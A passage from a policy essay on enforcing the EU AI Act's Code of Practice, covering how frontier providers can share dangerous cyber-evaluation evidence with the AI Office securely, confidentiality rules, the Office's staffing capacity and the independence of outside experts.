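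The civil-society groups are right that the AI Office has little reason to wait another year before insisting on the first set of evidence in the table, since the provider already has most of it. The Office can wait longer for the second set, as long as the provider limits access or widens its margin in the meantime. An immediate fine for a missing uplift study would be hard to justify when hardly anyone has done an adequate one.

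### Whether the details are too dangerous to share

A provider may object that a full record of its cyber tests would serve as a guide for attackers. The logs of a successful run could contain a working exploit for an unpatched flaw. If a regulator collected such logs from every frontier developer, it would become an attractive target for spies and criminals, and a single leak could cause the harm that the Code is meant to prevent.

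This is a serious objection to careless copying, but it applies to only a small part of the evidence. Criminals gain little from success rates, budgets, the number of refusals or the qualifications of the testers. The fictional company could answer most of the eight questions without disclosing any exploits.

Under Measure 7.7, a signatory must give the AI Office "access" to the Model Report. This need not mean sending a copy of the remaining dangerous material, and the AI Office can specify a secure channel. An inspector could read the most sensitive logs on a computer at the company, or watch a repeat of the attack there. The company could also report the flaw to the software's maker first and replace the exploit with a description until a fix is available, provided that the AI Office can inspect the original.

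Article 78 of the Act requires the AI Office to treat what it receives as confidential. Any independent experts it appoints must maintain suitable security protocols, and the Commission can end their appointment if they fail to protect business secrets. These rules make a leak less likely but cannot rule it out, so the AI Office should avoid storing exploits it doesn't need.

Confidentiality is harder to maintain once the Commission opens proceedings, because the accused provider has a right to see the file. If the file contains a competitor's test results, the Commission's rules normally limit unredacted access to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may not pass the documents on to their client. In exceptional cases, which could well include a working exploit, the Commission can withhold a document altogether.

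Only national security law can justify redactions, so a provider cannot withhold results merely because it considers them dangerous. Otherwise, the AI Office would receive the least information about the most capable models.

### Whether the AI Office can judge the evidence

Better reports will achieve little if the AI Office lacks the staff to read them. According to Soares, the Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 additional posts for enforcement, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. These teams have to cover all four specified risks, and a company under investigation can probably assign more cyber specialists to its defence than the AI Office can to the case.

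Reading the reports seems manageable on a rough calculation. Suppose there are ten frontier models with two reports a year each, and each report takes six people four weeks to examine properly. A team of 38 people who each work 44 weeks a year has 1,672 person-weeks, and the reports would take 480 of them, or about 29%. Five evaluations under Article 92, each taking ten people eight weeks, would add 400 person-weeks and bring the total to about 53%.

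The AI Office would then have little capacity left for a crisis such as the attack on Hugging Face. The calculation also assumes that all 38 people have the right skills. Touzet's advice to concentrate on a few providers follows almost inevitably from these numbers.

Outside help can fill part of the gap. Arab 48 reported that Virkkunen has referred to the recommendations of a scientific panel of 60 experts. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The Commission can appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, or choose other experts through an open call.

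Many people who can test a frontier model's hacking skills have worked for a company that builds one. When the Commission assesses an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with providers over at least the previous 12 months, but the regulation does not automatically exclude an expert who has had one. Excluding all such experts would shrink an already small pool, but an evaluator who hopes for more work from the same company has a reason to be lenient. The Commission could reduce this problem by paying for longer appointments and having a second expert check the most important results.

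The Code also helps a small regulator because the provider has to justify its decision, so the AI Office doesn't have to prove that the fictional company's model can take over a hospital. The Office only needs enough expertise to see that ten failed runs don't show that the model can't do it, and to ask for the other five logs.
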